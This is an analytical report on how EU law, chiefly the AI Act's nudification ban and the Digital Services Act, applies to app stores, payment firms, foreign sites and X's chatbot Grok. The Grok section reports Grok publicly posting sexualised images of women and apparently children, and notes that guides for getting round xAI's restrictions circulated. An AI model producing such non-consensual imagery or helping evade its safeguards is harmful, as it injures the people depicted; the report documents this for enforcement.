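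The Lisbon company breaches both points of the ban by supplying the app, regardless of what happens to the boy. The girl's parents can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which can act against the app in Germany. They can also sue the company on her behalf, probably in a German court, because EU rules generally let victims bring such claims where their life is centred.

None of these steps automatically removes the picture. The girl can ask the social network to take it down under the DSA, and a court can order the boy to delete his copies. Copies on other pupils' phones are harder to remove, and her parents may need help from the school or the police to find out who has them.

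## App stores, search engines and social networks

A service that only lists, links to or advertises a nudification app usually falls outside the ban, because it neither supplies the app under its own name nor uses it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies instead, and it requires every hosting service to deal with notices of illegal content. Very large services must also assess and reduce the risks they create. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

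### Notices of illegal content

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it removes the content quickly once it finds out. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users upload. An app store therefore isn't liable merely because one of its apps has a hidden nudification function.

A notice under Article 16 can end this protection. Anyone can send one, explaining where the content is and why it is illegal. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A company that then does nothing risks liability.

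The ban strengthens such notices, even though it doesn't mention app stores. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information about the sale of illegal products and services, so it now covers the store page or advertisement for a banned app. A person reporting an app can now cite Article 5 of the AI Act, whereas before 2 December they had to argue that the app broke data protection law, criminal law or the store's own rules. Citing Article 5 works best against an app that promises to undress anyone. A notice about a photo editor with weak filters probably doesn't give the store knowledge of illegal content, because the store would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

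Article 30 also requires app stores to collect a trader's name, address, proof of identity and payment account details before the trader can offer an app to EU consumers. An authority that can't identify an app's owner can therefore ask the store, although the owner may have given false details.

### The extra duties of very large services

Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit.

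These duties apply even without a notice. If nudification apps keep appearing in a very large store under new names, the store can't just wait for someone to report each one. It has to consider why its review process lets them through. A single app that gets through a good review process is not a breach.

| Service | Notices (Article 16) | Trader identity (Article 30) | Systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) |
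|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play, Apple App Store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook, Instagram | Yes | For marketplace functions | Yes |
| Google Search | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Small image-sharing site | Yes | Usually no | No |

Whether Article 16 of the DSA covers Google Search is disputed, because a search engine finds and indexes pages instead of storing them for users. The sites that Shultz and colleagues audited belong in the last row, where the DSA requires little more than responding to notices.

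The Commission enforces the systemic risk rules. It shares enforcement of the other duties with national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators. For companies with their European headquarters in Dublin, that is mainly the Irish coordinator.

### How people find the apps

Before the ban, nudification apps were easy to find in Apple's and Google's app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women. It counted 55 nudification apps on Google Play and 47 in the Apple App Store, many of them in both. The count included apps that put women in bikinis, which the ban doesn't cover. Together the apps had more than 700 million downloads worldwide, but some of those were by people who wanted a face-swapping or picture app for other reasons. Apple and Google removed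 some of the apps after the group contacted them.

Advertising brought in customers too. Mantzarlis, who later examined the ten most-visited nudification sites, counted more than 8,000 advertisements on Meta's services for one nudification business, Crush AI, in the first two weeks of 2025. The count came from Meta's public advertising library and doesn't measure how many people went on to make a fake. Meta sued the company behind Crush AI in June 2025.

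The evidence on search engines concerns websites that authorities had already closed. Shultz and colleagues found 47 records still in Google's index more than a month after authorities seized CFAKE, a site for sexual deepfakes. When they searched again in late September 2026, nearly four months after the seizure, results from CFAKE still appeared for ten MEPs. They used Google's custom search tool, whose results can differ from those of an ordinary search. The links no longer work, but the results still connect politicians' names with pornography. The researchers want search engines to remove all results for a domain automatically once authorities have seized it.

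None of these studies measures what EU users could find in the stores or advertisements in December 2026. The Commission's requests for information may produce some of that evidence.

### The requests of 2 December

On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission wrote to Apple about its App Store, to Google about its Play store and its search engine, and to Meta. These requests for information concerned the availability and spread of nudification apps on the companies' services. The Commission asked in particular:

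- whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence
- what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps
- how they were dealing with related risks on their services.

The Commission believes that people often get nudification apps mainly through app stores, but also through search engines. X was not among the recipients, but it was already under investigation over Grok.

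A request for information is not an accusation and doesn't oblige a company to remove anything. Like the AI Act, Article 67 of the DSA provides for two forms, a simple request and a request by decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. With a request by decision, the Commission can also impose a fine or daily penalties if the company doesn't answer. The Commission's announcement doesn't specify the form or the deadline. The Commission usually starts with a simple request and moves to a decision if the company doesn't cooperate.

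If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can open formal proceedings. A case against Meta over a different problem shows the next steps. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published one day after the requests, the Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta can now examine the file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators. The Commission can then formally decide that Meta has broken the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

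The Commission's suggestions in the scam case include verifying who is behind each advertisement, giving users an easy way to report large numbers of them, and training reviewers properly. It might want the same from Meta on nudification, and all three measures would make nudification apps harder to advertise.

That case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Companies often change their practices before that stage, and Apple and Google can remove an app within hours. The requests may therefore achieve more by attracting attention than by leading to a fine.

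### What Grok produced

The best-known nudification case in Europe involves Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, X let users edit other people's pictures. A user could type an instruction under any photo and Grok would make realistic changes to it, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. Grok often posted the result as a public reply, where the woman in the photo and her followers could see it.

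According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 140 a minute. The group also estimated that Grok had made some 23,000 sexualised images of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, and counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It didn't check whether the people depicted had consented.

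*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. That probably overstates it, since a picture of a child in swimwear doesn't necessarily meet the legal definition. But even if only a small share of the images met it, that would be hundreds or thousands.

Grok seems to have had few people working to prevent nudification. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and an outside estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

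In January, X's owner, Elon Musk, reportedly promised to stop Grok from making revealing or sexualised images in places where they were illegal, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). His AI company, xAI, announced technical restrictions, but they did not solve the problem completely. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as reported in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating openly. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

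### The DSA investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching those functions. At the same time, the Commission extended an older case about how X recommends posts, because X was switching to a system based on Grok.

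When the Commission opened the case, national coordinators lost their power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches, as Politis' *'X' Rated* explains. According to Belga News Agency's *European Commission investigates Grok over sexual AI images*, the Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and it could impose interim measures if X didn't adapt its service. The order to keep documents will expire within weeks unless the Commission has extended it.

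Much of the case may depend on X's risk reports. Vergnolle found that X didn't mention Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual reports. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, both of which Article 34 covers. X might argue that Grok is a separate product that doesn't belong in the reports, but Vergnolle's reading is convincing for a function that people use by typing under a post on X.

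The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission had announced no preliminary findings. Ten months is not unusually long for a DSA case. The first one against X took two years and ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine, partly over the blue ticks that X sells to users. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission promised to defend its decision, and it can expect a similar dispute if it fines X over Grok.

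The delay matters especially to victims. By comparison, the Amsterdam court, which had a narrower question to decide, ordered a stop to Grok's undressing of Dutch residents in images five weeks after Offlimits applied to it.

### How the ban applies to a built-in generator

If Grok behaved today as it did last winter, the company that supplies it could be in breach of the ban, and the AI Office would handle the case. Grok is a general assistant, so the Office would probably have to use the second provider test. Last winter's events would make that fairly easy. Users needed only a short instruction in ordinary language and did not have to modify the chatbot, which repeatedly produced the same kind of picture. xAI also offered a "spicy" mode in its video generator, which makes it hard to argue that sexual requests were unforeseeable.

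An authority would have a harder case against the restricted version. It would need to show that the guides Clubic describes still work, and that xAI either failed to take adequate precautions or was slow to fix a reported weakness. Fakes from earlier in the year that remain on Grok's website wouldn't prove that the current system makes new ones.

The two laws also cover different images. Many of last winter's images showed women in bikinis or transparent clothing. The ban would not cover those that exposed no intimate parts, but the DSA still can, because X has to reduce the risk of gender-based violence on its service even when the individual images are lawful.

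The ban covers every version of Grok on the EU market. But the DSA investigation concerns Grok's functions within X, so it may do nothing about the separate website where Wired found the deepfakes.

Restricting Grok only where the images are illegal, as Musk reportedly promised, could be enough for the AI Act, provided that the block works for people in the EU and isn't trivial to avoid. It wouldn't be enough for X, which would still have to deal with fake nudes under the DSA if, for example, someone in another country made one of a Spanish woman and posted it where her colleagues in Madrid would see it.

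Vergnolle questions whether new rules are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. She is right that the DSA already gave the Commission a strong case against X, but a DSA case depends mainly on whether the platform managed its risks properly, which leads to long arguments about reports and procedures. Under the ban, officials can test for themselves much of what matters, which is whether the chatbot makes fake nudes and has adequate safeguards. The ban should therefore be the more direct route for a case like Grok, if the AI Office has the staff to use it.

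### When both laws apply to the same chatbot

The European Parliament and Council foresaw that a built-in chatbot could lead to two cases. Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus on AI therefore makes the DSA's risk assessment, risk reduction and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems built into a very large platform or search engine. If a social network wants to add an image generator, it first assesses the risks itself, and the Commission's DSA officials then review that assessment. They may ask the AI Office whether the generator breaches the ban.

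A platform can't use this arrangement to delay an AI Act case, because the recital leaves the AI Office free to investigate and punish breaches afterwards and doesn't require the office to wait for the DSA officials to finish. The arrangement saves work when a platform assesses its AI honestly. It would have achieved little with Grok because, according to Vergnolle, X's annual reports didn't assess the chatbot.

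The recital also requires the AI Office and national authorities to coordinate with DSA enforcers and exchange views regularly. They must take account of each other's fines for the same conduct, so that the total is proportionate. For a group with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion under the DSA and €1.4 billion under the AI Act, and a combined €2.6 billion for one faulty image function would be very hard to justify.

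The rule counts only fines from final decisions. If X were still challenging a DSA fine in court, the AI Office might not have to consider that fine yet, and a judge might have to adjust the total later. It is also not always clear whether the conduct is the same. Failing to assess a chatbot's risks is a different breach from supplying it without safeguards, but both could involve the same missing filter.

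Under the recital, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X gave DSA officials an internal test showing that Grok complied with most requests to undress people, the AI Office would need X's consent to use the test in a case under the ban, and X would have little reason to give it.

The rule reasonably protects companies from being drawn into one case by their cooperation in another, but it is odd here because both teams work for the Commission. The AI Office can avoid most of the difficulty by asking X for the same test under its own powers. It may also be able to use what it has learned to decide what to ask for. In *Spanish Banks* (1992), a competition case, the Court of Justice barred national authorities from using certain Commission documents as evidence but didn't require them to ignore the contents when deciding whether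 to open a case. It is uncertain whether that reasoning applies here. Public evidence doesn't raise this problem, so officials from both teams can test a chatbot and compare the results.

### Payment firms, hosts and domain registrars

Nudification sites also depend on payment firms to process customers' money, web hosts to store the sites, and registrars to sell them domain names. Shultz and colleagues want all three, along with app stores, to have due-diligence duties, which would require them to check whom they serve and act on signs of illegal business.

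The proposal responds to a real weakness in enforcement, since the operators are often anonymous or outside the EU. But they rely on reputable companies to make millions of euros a year. A payment firm has an address, a licence it could lose and a record of where the money goes. If it closes a site's account, the site loses income even if nobody can find its owner.

Besides using the Digital Fairness Act, Shultz and colleagues suggest a "failure to prevent" offence on the British model. Under the UK Bribery Act 2010, for example, a company is liable if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to benefit it, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. But a nudification site is a payment firm's customer and doesn't act on its behalf, so the offence would have to go considerably further than the British one to cover payment firms.

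Web hosts count as hosting services under the DSA, so they already have to deal with notices. Payment firms must identify their business customers under anti-money-laundering rules. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires registrars to collect accurate details of domain owners and to answer justified requests for them within 72 hours. Better use of these rules would help identify operators, but none requires a payment firm or registrar to look for nudification sites.

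The main objection to a wider duty is that these companies would drop lawful customers too. A payment firm earns little from any one small website, and it can't easily tell whether the people pictured on a site consented. If it risks a large fine, its cheapest option is to refuse all sexual content. Something similar happened in July 2025, when the games store itch.io hid its adult games, including legal ones, from search after pressure over payments. Performers who make synthetic pictures of themselves, which the ban allows, could lose their accounts in the same way.

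A registrar can't remove one tool from a website, so it has to suspend the whole domain or do nothing. Suspension is acceptable for a site that only offers nudification, but not for a large model library with a few illegal demonstrations. Operators can also switch to cryptocurrency payments, a less careful host or a new domain. They would lose some customers by doing so, though, and these measures can be useful even if they don't stop every operator.

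A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require payment firms, hosts and registrars to stop serving a site within a few days of an authority finding that it breaches the ban. The authority would decide what is illegal, and the site could challenge that decision in court. The duty would not cover sites that no authority has examined, so it would still depend on regulators acting on their own initiative.

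## Services run from outside the EU

The ban applies to nudification services offered to people in the EU, wherever they are run from. But an operator with no office, staff or money in the EU can ignore an authority's orders, so the authority may have to cut off access to the site instead. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to EU visitors.

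### How far the ban reaches

Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service there, wherever the company and its servers are located.

The AI Act doesn't explain when a foreign website supplies the EU market. The general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, has a test for online sales that authorities can probably apply to AI systems too. According to Financier Worldwide's *European Union adopts new regulation on market surveillance and product compliance*, a product is available in the EU under that test if the seller directs its activities, by any means, to a member state. Merely being able to open the website there isn't enough. Baker McKenzie's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the new responsible economic operator requirement* lists the language of the offer, the means of payment and the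 delivery area among the factors.

Nudification sites deliver pictures through a browser, so language, payment and advertising matter more than delivery areas in showing which countries they target. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), a consumer law case, the Court of Justice treated paying a search engine to reach customers in other countries as a sign that a business was targeting them. Advertisements aimed at people in Germany would be similar evidence against a nudification site. Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta's services for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

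Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU, so companies can't avoid the Act by moving the work abroad and sending back the results. For example, if a man in Vienna pays a studio in Belgrade to make a fake nude of his colleague, the studio breaches the ban even if it runs the system only in Serbia, because it is a deployer and he uses the output in Austria.

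The output rule adds less against providers. It brings them within the Act's scope, but an authority must still show that they did something the ban forbids, and the Act defines both placing on the market and putting into service as supply in the EU. Suppose a Brazilian site serves only Brazilians, and one of them sends a fake nude to a friend in Lisbon. The friend may be using the output in the EU, but the site's operator hasn't supplied the system there. Recital 22 of the original Act also refers to output that is "intended" for use in the EU, which this picture wasn't. An authority could argue that the operator uses the system itself, because the system runs on the operator's servers, but that argument is weak when the customer chooses the photograph and orders the picture.

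### Payments, country blocks and VPNs

How these rules apply depends on what the operator does to attract EU customers or keep them out. The table assumes that a company in Hong Kong runs the site.

| What the site does | Does it supply the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Has a German version and shows prices in euros | Yes |
| Is only in English but regularly sells to customers in the EU | Probably |
| Blocks visitors from the EU effectively | No, from the date of the block |
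| Blocks them, but a few get in through a VPN | Probably not |
| Blocks them, but advises them to use a VPN | Yes |

Prices in euros and payment methods used mainly in one country, such as the Dutch system iDEAL, are better evidence than accepting payments from the EU. Accepting such payments is not decisive on its own, since Visa and Mastercard work almost everywhere. The operator's sales records also matter, because card payments usually reveal the country of the customer's bank. An operator that regularly sells to Austrians would find it hard to claim that it doesn't serve Austria.

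A country block checks each visitor's internet address against a list of addresses by country and turns away visitors from the EU. An operator whose block works has left the EU market, but it remains liable for what it supplied between 2 December 2026 and the date of the block. The block also doesn't stop users elsewhere from uploading photographs of women in the EU.

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's connection through a server in another country, so someone in Vienna can appear to be in New York. If a few people use a VPN to get past a service's genuine block on EU users, the operator hasn't directed the service at them. The operator's position is weaker if it knows where they are, for instance because it keeps charging the same Austrian cards after the block.

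The result is different when an authority orders the block. If Italian internet providers block the site on its order and Italians reach it through a VPN, the operator is still offering the service in Italy and still breaking the law.

### Which authority acts

No single authority is responsible for an operator without an EU address. Each national authority protects its own market, so any country where the site is available can open a case. The AI Office takes the case only if the service belongs to one of the two groups it supervises, such as a foreign chatbot that runs on its developer's own general-purpose model.

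This gives victims many authorities to turn to, but none of them has to act first, so each may wait for another. The authority with the most complaints or the best technical staff could investigate, and the others could rely on its work through the notification procedure. Article 74(11) of the AI Act promotes joint investigations only for high-risk systems, but the general market surveillance law allows authorities to cooperate in other cases.

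The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, whom authorities can contact. A dedicated nudification site normally supplies neither, so it doesn't have to appoint one. Regulation 2019/1020 also requires a responsible business in the EU, but only for certain goods with a CE mark, the label manufacturers put on products such as toys and machinery.

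The GDPR's lead authority system applies only to companies established in the EU, so any national data protection authority can act against a site run from outside the EU that targets people in its country. Italy's authority did this against Clothoff in 2025.

### Finding the operator

Market surveillance authorities already had trouble tracing online sellers of physical goods. The European Commission's *Commission notice on fulfilment centres* lists this among their main difficulties, along with the growing number of sellers outside the EU. Customs officers can at least stop a parcel at the border, but a nudification site sends only data and can easily change its name and server.

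An investigator would normally start with the terms of use, the domain registration and the company that hosts the site. But the terms may name a shell company, the registration may show only a privacy service, and the host may be hidden. All ten sites in the December audit used Cloudflare, according to the Austrian Green party's press release *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026). Cloudflare speeds up websites and protects them from attacks by passing traffic through its own servers, which usually hides the address of the site's server.

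However, Cloudflare and other suppliers may know more about the operator than the public does. Eight of the ten sites let people log in with a Google account, and at least five took payments through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Someone had to open accounts to set this up and, for payments, usually had to provide a bank account. Some operators use intermediaries that collect the money under another name, so a payment firm's records may identify only the intermediary.

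A market surveillance authority can't always demand these records itself, so it may need help from the police, a court or a financial regulator. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if they have an agreement with those regulators that protects it. Police can use international treaties on criminal evidence, but these don't normally help with an administrative fine.

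Even a successful search for a service's operator may lead to a company that owns almost nothing. MLex (2025) reported that the Italian data protection authority identified a company in the British Virgin Islands as Clothoff's operator. An authority can issue an order with only a company's name, but the name doesn't reveal who runs the site or where the money goes.

### When the operator ignores an order

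The Slovenian authority must give the Hong Kong company a chance to respond, but it can continue the case if the company doesn't answer. If the authority has no postal address for the company, national law determines how it can deliver the order, for example by public notice.

After the deadline, the authority can prohibit the service in Slovenia and notify the other countries. If it finds a serious risk, it must also notify the Commission immediately through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance law requires the authority to base that finding on an assessment of the nature of the hazard and its likelihood. A site that undresses people in any photograph should easily qualify as a serious risk.

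The ban is binding on services run from outside the EU, but it doesn't by itself shut down a server in Hong Kong. Its main practical value is that it gives app stores, web hosts and payment firms a clear reason to stop working with the site, because they no longer have to decide for themselves whether the service is illegal.

Article 17 also allows the authority to warn the public by publishing information that users need for their protection. But a warning that names a nudification site may bring that site new customers. For this reason, Mantzarlis identified the sites in the article only by short codes. An authority could do the same, or give the names only to the companies that need to act.

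### Removing content and blocking a website

Article 14(4)(k) of Regulation 2019/1020 is the strongest tool against an operator who can't be found or won't cooperate. It lets the authority first require that content referring to the product be removed from an "online interface", or that people who open the interface see a warning. If nobody complies, the authority can require online service providers to restrict access to the interface, and it can ask "a relevant third party" to carry this out.

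The European Union's (2024) consolidated text defines an online interface as a website, part of a website or an app run by an economic operator or on its behalf. The legislators wrote the rule with online shops in mind. If internet providers block a shop that sells dangerous toys, the toys can still turn up elsewhere. A nudification site is both the shop and the product, so blocking it also cuts visitors off from the tool.

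The definition probably leaves out independent pages that recommend nudification tools. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, examined ten nudification websites and found that Google's first results led to pages comparing and promoting them. A publisher that earns a commission from an operator might be acting on the operator's behalf, but an unpaid one wouldn't be, so an authority would have to use the DSA or national law against it.

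The authority can use Article 14(4)(k) only under these conditions:

- the product presents a serious risk
- no other effective means can eliminate that risk
- somebody has failed to comply with a request to remove content or display a warning before the authority restricts access
- the measure is proportionate and respects freedom of expression, the media and data protection law.

An authority can meet the "no other effective means" condition without having tried everything. If an operator has ignored orders from two other countries, a third authority can reasonably conclude that another order won't work. But it would still have to explain why it couldn't rely on the web host, for instance. Blocking a photo editor would be much harder to justify if its provider answers the authority's letters and is repairing a filter.

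Member states decide whether an authority uses the power alone, through another public body or by applying to a court. Applying to a court adds delay but also protects lawful websites. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), a copyright case, the Court of Justice accepted an order that required an internet provider to block a site, provided the block made access at least difficult and did not unnecessarily deprive people of lawful information. A block on a dedicated nudification site should pass that test, because the site has little or no lawful content.

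The simplest blocking method uses the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into a numerical address. An internet provider can set its own DNS servers not to translate the name. People can get round this by changing a setting or using a VPN, and the website's operator can register a new name.

Blocking a site's IP address is harder to get around, but it can also block unrelated sites because many Cloudflare customers share addresses. In 2025, Spanish internet providers blocked such addresses to stop illegal football streams, and unrelated websites became unavailable during matches. Since all ten sites in the audit use Cloudflare, an authority should probably avoid this method. It could instead ask Cloudflare to stop serving those sites in its country.

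Website blocks can be worthwhile even though some people will get around them. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues found that when British internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users mostly moved to other piracy sites. Piracy fell and use of legal services rose after providers blocked 19 sites in 2013. If the same holds for nudification, authorities should block the leading sites together. The comparison is imperfect because people who want fake nudes have no legal alternative.

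In June 2026, Italy blocked a pornographic site with AI-generated fakes of women from politics and show business, according to Euronews' *Italien sperrt KI-Porno-Deepfakes von Frauen aus Politik und Showbiz* (2026). The site hosted pictures and wasn't a nudification tool, but blocking such a tool involves the same technical step.

If one country blocks a site, the others don't have to block it. They need only take "appropriate restrictive measures", and the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke gives withdrawal from the market as an example but doesn't mention blocking. One country could therefore block the site while another only issues a prohibition, which the operator could ignore.

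### Collecting a fine abroad

Authorities will probably find it easier to impose a fine on a foreign operator than to collect it. Courts in many countries, including the United States and places that follow English common law, such as the British Virgin Islands, refuse to enforce another state's fines. If the Hong Kong company has no money in the EU, the Slovenian authority may have nothing to seize.

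Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties totalling about €95 million on Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb complained that the company was still ignoring European authorities. Unlike a typical nudification site, Clearview has a known name, address and management.

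Even within the EU, collecting a national fine in another member state can be difficult. The EU's system for recognising financial penalties covers only certain fines, mainly those that a court with criminal jurisdiction can review. Fines from the AI Office are easier to enforce, because the EU Treaties make the Commission's financial decisions enforceable in every member state.

The most promising source of money is an account with a payment firm in the EU. PayPal's European company is in Luxembourg, and Revolut has a bank in Lithuania. If an operator keeps a balance with one of them, an authority may be able to have it frozen under national law. The authority would have to act before the operator learns of the case, because the operator can move the balance in minutes. The operator's right to be heard makes this difficult unless a court can freeze the account first.

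A victim who wins compensation has a somewhat better chance of collecting it abroad than an authority has of collecting a fine, because many countries recognise foreign civil judgments. But the main international treaty on such judgments, the 2019 Hague Convention, excludes privacy claims, and the victim would still have to find the operator's assets.

An unpaid fine can still be useful because it makes opening an office or bank account in the EU risky for the operator, and it may discourage investors and business partners. These effects matter more to a company that hopes to become respectable than to someone who plans to close the site and start another.

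### The audit of ten sites

The best evidence on these sites comes from the audit by Indicator and Agora Digitale Transformation. The researchers chose the ten most-visited sites using traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. On the morning of 2 December, they checked whether the sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy.

They used an AI-generated test picture so as not to upload a real person's photograph without consent. Mantzarlis reports these results:

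| Result | Sites out of ten |
|---|---|
| Still accessible from Germany and Italy on 2 December | 9 |
| Rejected the picture because of its content | 0 |
| Started undressing it without payment | 8 |
| Showed a nude result for free | 6 |

The Greens' press release gives the last result as five. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but the difference hardly affects the overall findings. The test results cover all ten sites, so the researchers presumably tested the tenth before it disappeared.

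The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, about one in six of their more than 38 million visits worldwide. An operator that blocked the EU would lose a substantial part of its audience but could keep most of it. Many of the sites can also turn a photograph into an explicit video, with a menu of sexual acts and poses.

The missing site was governed by Estonian law, and it appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU. Its disappearance is weak evidence that the ban works on operators within the EU's reach, because it is a single site and no authority had announced an order against it. The operator may have closed it voluntarily, moved it to a new address or had a technical fault. The ban may still work on such operators, since a business with ties to Estonia has more to fear from an EU authority than one in Hong Kong.

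Most of the sites relied on a consent tick-box, but the test used an invented person and had several other limits. The researchers didn't learn what the sites do with photographs after customers upload them. Two sites required payment before undressing the picture, so the test doesn't show what they do for paying customers.

Access from Germany and Italy makes an EU-wide block very unlikely, but it doesn't prove access from all 27 countries. Similarweb's figures are estimates, and people who use a VPN may appear under the wrong country. The list covers only websites, not phone apps or programs that people run on their own computers.

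NewsIreland.EU reports that Green MEPs commissioned the research. They campaigned for the ban and want it enforced quickly, so they had an interest in the result. That is a reason to check the findings, and anyone can repeat the main test by opening the sites.

### Was the first day a failure?

The Greens read the audit as evidence that nobody was enforcing the ban. Lena Schilling, the Austrian Green MEP, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The 81 MEPs who wrote to the Commission in November wanted active enforcement from the first day, investigations into Meta and money for victims, according to Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026).

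The European Commission described that same day as the start of enforcement. Its requests to the app stores, Google Search and Meta may make nudification tools harder to find, but none was an order to any of the ten sites, most of which are the responsibility of national authorities.

The nine sites open on the first day are better evidence of how operators responded to the ban than of how well the authorities enforce it. The operators had more than four months after the law's publication to leave the EU market, and nearly all of them stayed. The authorities couldn't punish a breach of the ban before 2 December. Even if an authority had shared its findings with an operator that morning, a measure that nobody disputed would have counted as justified only in early February 2027.

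The Greens' point about preparation is stronger. Authorities could have listed the largest sites, traced their operators and drafted the first letters before December. Germany's and Italy's authorities may have done so without announcing it. Austria couldn't have, because it had no such authority.

Repeating the audit in spring 2027 would be a fairer test. It should include the same operators under new names, since a site that moved to another address would otherwise count as a success for the ban. Köver doubts that a ban can work when providers can keep operating in the remotest corners of the internet. A second audit could show whether they do and whether they keep their customers.

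### What happened after earlier actions

Before the EU ban, authorities in several countries had used consumer, privacy and online safety laws against nudification services, with varying results.

| Action | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco lawsuit, August 2024 | Operators of 16 popular sites | By June 2025, ten sites were offline or closed to California |
| Italian order, October 2025 | Clothoff | The site remained in business |
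| British fine, November 2025 | Itai Tech, operator of Undress.cc | The site blocked British visitors |
| Australian warning, September 2025 | A company based in Britain | It withdrew its services from Australia |

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, brought the largest case, against the operators of 16 nudification sites that had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. He sued under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the operators broke state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The defendants included companies in the United States, Britain and Estonia, as well as people he couldn't yet identify. One American company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites.

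Ten out of 16 is an impressive result for one city, but some of those ten sites only blocked Californians and could still serve Europe, while the others closed. The case took about ten months to get that far, which suggests that EU authorities shouldn't expect every site to disappear within weeks.

The Italian data protection authority's order against Clothoff was faster but narrower. It banned the operator from processing Italian users' data but didn't close the site elsewhere. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* still named Clothoff among the leading sites that autumn.

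Britain's regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check the ages of visitors to a site with pornographic content, and another £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Neither fine was for making fake nudes. Itai Tech was also a defendant in the San Francisco case, but that lawsuit hadn't stopped it from operating in Britain. It blocked British visitors after Ofcom began to investigate.

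Australia's eSafety Commissioner got a similar result without a fine. She issued a formal warning to a company whose services had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and had featured in cases of fake nudes of school pupils. The company faced a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. It withdrew from Australia in November 2025, about two months after the warning.

In these cases, operators blocked a single country when they had something to lose there or the market was small enough to give up. An EU order could achieve more because it can extend to all 27 member states. An operator might still prefer to block the EU, lose one visit in six, and keep serving the rest of the world. Such a block would make the tool harder, but not impossible, for people in the EU to reach.

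Private companies have also had mixed results. Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind Crush AI and blocks searches for words such as "nudify", but AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that the problem continued. Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram in the weeks after 10 September 2025.

There is little sign that these actions shrank the overall market. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The ten sites in the 2026 audit had more than 38 million visits in a month. These figures don't suggest a decline, but they don't prove that traffic almost quadrupled, because the two lists may contain different sites.

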